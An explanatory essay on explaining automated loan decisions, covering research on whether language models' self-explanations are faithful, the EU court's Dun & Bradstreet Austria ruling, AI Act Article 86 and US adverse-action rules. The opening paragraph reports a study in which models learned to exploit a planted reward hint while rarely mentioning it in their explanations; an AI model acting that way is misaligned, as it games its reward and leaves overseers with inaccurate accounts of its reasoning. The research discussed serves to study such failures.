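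Models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers when training includes no such penalty. Yanda Chen and colleagues trained models in six artificial settings where following a planted hint earned a high reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the hint on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

#### Can a reader predict the model's next answer?

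Another test is whether a self-explanation helps someone predict the model's output for an altered prompt. Suppose the lender's model recommends refusal and its output cites the past default as the reason. A reader would expect a different recommendation for the same applicant with a clean record. If the model still recommends refusal, the explanation has misled the reader, even if it sounded sensible.

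Yanda Chen and colleagues applied this test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, which implies that it would also answer yes for penguins. Their tests showed that the models' explanations often led to wrong predictions of their answers to related questions, and that explanations people found more plausible were not more accurate.

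A later study is more favorable. Harry Mayne and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), tested 18 models on 7,000 altered prompts about subjects such as health and business. They measured how far an explanation closes the gap between a reader's accuracy without it and perfect accuracy:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader predicts 70 percent of answers correctly without the explanation and 76 percent with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent. The models' self-explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent. They were also more useful than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outside observer lacks. But 5 to 15 percent of the self-explanations were seriously misleading.

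These results are consistent with the poor scores on the hint test. A self-explanation can describe the ordinary reasons for an answer well enough to predict similar cases but still leave out an unusual influence, such as a professor's opinion. An applicant who wants to know whether more savings would help may therefore get a useful answer from the model. An auditor who suspects the applicant's name affected the recommendation should change the name and run the model again.

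Models are worse at describing the smallest change that would alter their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne and colleagues asked models to edit an input so that their answer would change. The edits usually worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little to alter the answer. If the lender's model writes that savings of 8,000 would have been enough, the lender should put 8,000 in the file and run the model again before passing the advice on to the applicant.

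## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

A lender may not be free to choose which of the four questions it answers. Several laws entitle people to some kind of explanation, but they ask for different things:

| Law | What the person must learn | Nearest question | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | The logic of a fully automated decision | Algorithm clarity, in plain words | In force |
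| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Input importance | Effect on loans unclear before December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The principal reasons for refusing credit | Input importance, without numbers | In force |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | The key factors that lowered a credit score | Input importance | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria a platform uses to recommend content | Input importance, for the whole system | In force |
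| Colorado's AI law | The data behind a refusal | None of the four | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of them expressly asks for a counterfactual, though the EU's highest court has suggested that one may be enough.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to the customer, and the company went to court, arguing that the logic was a trade secret.

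In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the law. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which didn't explain her score. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her for insufficient credit standing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had provided nothing new. CK sued again, and in 2022 a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

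The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least the following:

- the personal data that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether her explanation was accurate.

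Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this is "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The court reasoned that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest such a decision without understanding why it was made.

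Under the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" briefly and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The person must also understand how the company used that data, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complicated.

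This requires algorithm clarity, judged by what the recipient can understand. A printout of the lender's 500 trees would not meet that standard. It is less clear whether the one-line loan formula would, since the court was writing about complex formulas, but a lender would be safer turning it into a table of points. People in John-Mathews's experiment could answer many questions about the model using a complete scorecard of this kind.

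The words "actually applied" also make fidelity a legal requirement. CK had received an explanation that was easy to understand but didn't match the result. The court held that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had described, the company must explain the difference. A lender would therefore find it hard to defend an attribution that assigns importance to an input its model ignores, as Shapley values computed with conditional draws can.

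The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, but left the Vienna court to decide. "Result" could mean the score or the decision. If it means the score, the lender could tell the refused applicant that another thousand in savings would have added 2 points, which is an answer about influence. If it means the decision, the lender would say how much more the applicant needed to save to get the loan. The second answer is more useful to someone deciding whether to apply again.

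A letter that covers both readings might say:

> A computer program made this decision without human involvement. It used four facts about you: your income of 40,000, your savings of 2,000, your past default and your lack of a guarantor. Each thousand of income adds half a point, and each thousand of savings adds 2. A past default takes points away. A guarantor adds points only for people without a past default. You scored 9 and needed 30. With savings of 13,000 and the same income, you would have got the loan.

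This answers the questions of how the algorithm works, which inputs influence the result, and what would change it. It doesn't rank the four facts by importance, and the judgment doesn't clearly require it to.

The EU may still change the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a European Commission proposal that would let companies refuse, delay or charge for some requests, including those made for reasons other than data protection. An applicant collecting evidence of discrimination might then get no answer. The proposal would also have loosened the limits on fully automated decisions, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance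 on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still have to negotiate the final text, so the existing right continues to apply.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

The Court of Justice of the EU accepted that trade secrets and other people's data can limit what a company has to disclose, but not that they justify withholding everything. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied people access if it would expose a trade secret.

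If the lender considered its weights a secret, it would still have to give the formula to the authority. The authority could then order the lender to send the letter above without the sentence about half a point and 2 points. The applicant could still challenge the record of the default or report an error in the savings figure. If the applicant suspected a mistake in the calculation, the authority could check the score or order the lender to reveal more.

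This is a sensible compromise, but it can be too slow for most people who need a phone or a loan. CK waited more than five years after the federal court's ruling for the judgment, which only interpreted the law and sent the dispute back to Vienna.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions made without human involvement, although the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions people make with the help of an AI system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's website, gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization using the system. These must cover the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

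The right applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. One of these is assessing a person's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer organization BEUC concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does.

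The phrase "main elements" is closest to input importance, but Article 86 doesn't say how to choose them. If a loan officer had refused the applicant after seeing the score, the lender might write:

> An AI system gave your application a score of 9. We normally lend at 30 or more. A loan officer reviewed the score and your file and decided to refuse the loan. The main elements of the decision were your past default and your low savings.

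BEUC argues that the court's interpretation of "meaningful" in CK's case should apply here too. It also wants explanations to help people recognize violations of the AI Act, such as a lack of human oversight. On this view, if the loan officer always follows the system's recommendations, the letter should make that clear.

It is uncertain when applicants can start using Article 86. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, by the privacy think tank FPF, lists 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable. But the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment published in July, postpones many of the rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponed provisions include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. A lender could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until that rule applies.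 An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses, which already exists.

Even after December 2027, a lender may be able to keep using an older model without explaining it under Article 86. The amended Act generally applies to systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly.

### Refusing credit in the United States

Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, American lenders have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of their decision. If they refuse, they must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes a rule that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. So telling the refused applicant about the 9 points would not be enough.

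According to the regulator's official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for its decision, and more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal factor even if its connection to repayment is unclear, so "age of automobile" may have to appear. But the lender doesn't need to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

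These reasons are an answer about importance, without amounts and sometimes without directions. To choose them, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the baseline applicant's points are the average for all applicants, and those who only just pass get 20 points from income and 10 from savings:

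| Factor | Refused applicant | All applicants | Shortfall | Just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Savings | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Past default | −15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the lack of a guarantor ranks second among the reasons, although finding one wouldn't have changed this applicant's score. When the comparison is with applicants who just passed, the only reasons left are the default and savings. The CFPB accepts either method, so two lenders with the same formula could lawfully give the same person different reasons. The baseline matters here for the same reason it does with Shapley values.

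The shortest notice that follows the second method would be:

> We cannot approve your application. Principal reasons: past default on a loan; savings.

An applicant who never defaulted would know at once that something was wrong, but someone planning to apply again wouldn't learn how much to save.

If a lender uses both computer scoring and a loan officer, the reasons it gives for refusing a loan must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant fails the scoring, the reasons must be factors that were scored. If the applicant passes the scoring but the loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must be things the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the officer then refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

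The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender to say so if it relied on information from outside its own files and the application. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries. These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the principal reasons.

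#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In two circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the CFPB warned lenders that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that they shouldn't pick reasons from a sample form if the real ones were different. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). NCLC (2025), a consumer law center, points out that the agency didn't criticize any of the specific interpretations. The agency did plan to reduce enforcement.

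The duty to give accurate reasons remained because it is in the regulation. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the agency's later removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B, but doesn't report any change to the duty to give reasons.

A lender that uses a language model would find this duty especially hard to meet, because it would have to test the reasons the model writes before putting them in a notice.

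### Rules about data and criteria

Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state has since adopted detailed rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

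The refused applicant would get a list of the four inputs with their values. If somebody had typed savings of 2,000 instead of 20,000, the applicant could have the error corrected, and the score would rise from 9 to 45. The list could therefore lead to approval without answering any of the four questions. But if all the data were right, the list wouldn't show which inputs had mattered or whether the model had used them sensibly.

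The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish the most significant criteria behind their recommendations and explain why some matter more than others. This information describes the system as a whole, so a user may still not know why a particular video appeared.

### Is a counterfactual enough?

People disagree about what a lender owes the applicants it refuses, beyond what the law requires. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell thought an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. They argued that counterfactuals could do all three without revealing how the model works internally. If they are right, a lender need not provide importance scores.

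One argument for this position is that applicants can use counterfactuals as evidence of how a lender treats people. If the applicant returns with savings of 13,000 and nothing else changed, and the lender refuses again, the lender has not kept to the standard it described. If a counterfactual changes only the applicant's race, it proves that race made a difference. An attribution of −19 for the default is much harder to use as evidence, because the applicant can't check it without the baseline and the model.

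Counterfactuals are better at proving unfair treatment than fair treatment. A counterfactual can leave race unchanged even when the model uses race, and a dishonest lender can manipulate the search for counterfactuals. An applicant who receives a single counterfactual that looks honest can't rule out either problem.

In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2020), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò argue that explanations of single decisions can mislead the public about the values built into a model. They want organizations to disclose a system's goal, how they measure success, and how well the system does by that measure. Reuben Binns similarly argues in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018) that decision-makers should justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept.

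Under these proposals, the lender would have to explain more than it does in its letter to the applicant. It would have to say whether the model is meant to predict repayment or profit, and how many of the people it refuses would have repaid. It would also have to say why a default counts forever, why it subtracts as many points as 30,000 of income would add, and why a guarantor can't help someone who has defaulted. "Savings of 13,000 would have been enough" is true whatever the answers are, so it doesn't reveal them, and neither would the four Shapley values.

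The laws described here mostly don't require an explanation to show that the reasons for a decision are good ones. A lender in the United States may have to name a car's age as a reason, but needn't show in the notice that it is a good reason. The Court of Justice requires companies to explain the principles they applied, but not to defend them in the explanation. BEUC goes further and wants explanations to include the system's purpose and help people discover biased data or poor validation.

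Loi and colleagues are right that explaining one refusal cannot show that the lender's rule is reasonable. But the justification for the rule is the same for every applicant, so the lender could publish it once for regulators and researchers to examine. Applicants may not be the best people to examine it, since people in Belton and colleagues' experiment who also saw the exact rule were no better at spotting wrong decisions. Applicants would get more from a public justification and an individual counterfactual together than from either alone. Importance scores would still help the lender choose which reasons to list.

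### What disclosure costs

The most common objection to detailed explanations is that people will game the system. The refused applicant could reach the letter's 13,000 with a one-day loan from a relative. The American notice, which mentions only "savings", is less useful to cheats and honest applicants alike. The lender could reduce the problem by using average savings over six months. Inputs that are hard to fake, such as a past default, are also harder to game. If people respond by actually saving more, and savings make repayment more likely, the lender benefits.

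Explanations can also help a competitor copy the model. Suppose the competitor knows that the lender uses a weighted sum and obtains two exact counterfactuals for the refused applicant. One raises savings to 12.5 and leaves income at 40, and the other raises income to 82 and leaves savings at 2. The straight line through these two points gives the lender's rule for everyone with a past default:

approve if savings + income / 4 ≥ 22.5

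The competitor still doesn't know the scores, but it can predict all of these decisions. If it also knows that income and savings count the same for everyone, it needs only two more counterfactuals, one for applicants with neither a default nor a guarantor and one for those with a guarantor but no default. Four letters would then reveal the whole decision rule, even if an authority had allowed the lender to keep its weights secret. Rounding the figures up, as the letter does with 13,000, makes copying less exact. A model made of 500 trees would take many more letters to copy.

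The third drawback is the risk to other people's privacy. The expert in CK's case wanted her to have a year's worth of scores, which could have exposed other people's credit ratings. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that such data, like trade secrets, must first go to an authority or court. Some explanation methods create a similar risk. FACE draws its suggestions from real cases in the data, so a refused applicant might receive the income, savings and credit history of an actual borrower. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that even explanations based on gradients can reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
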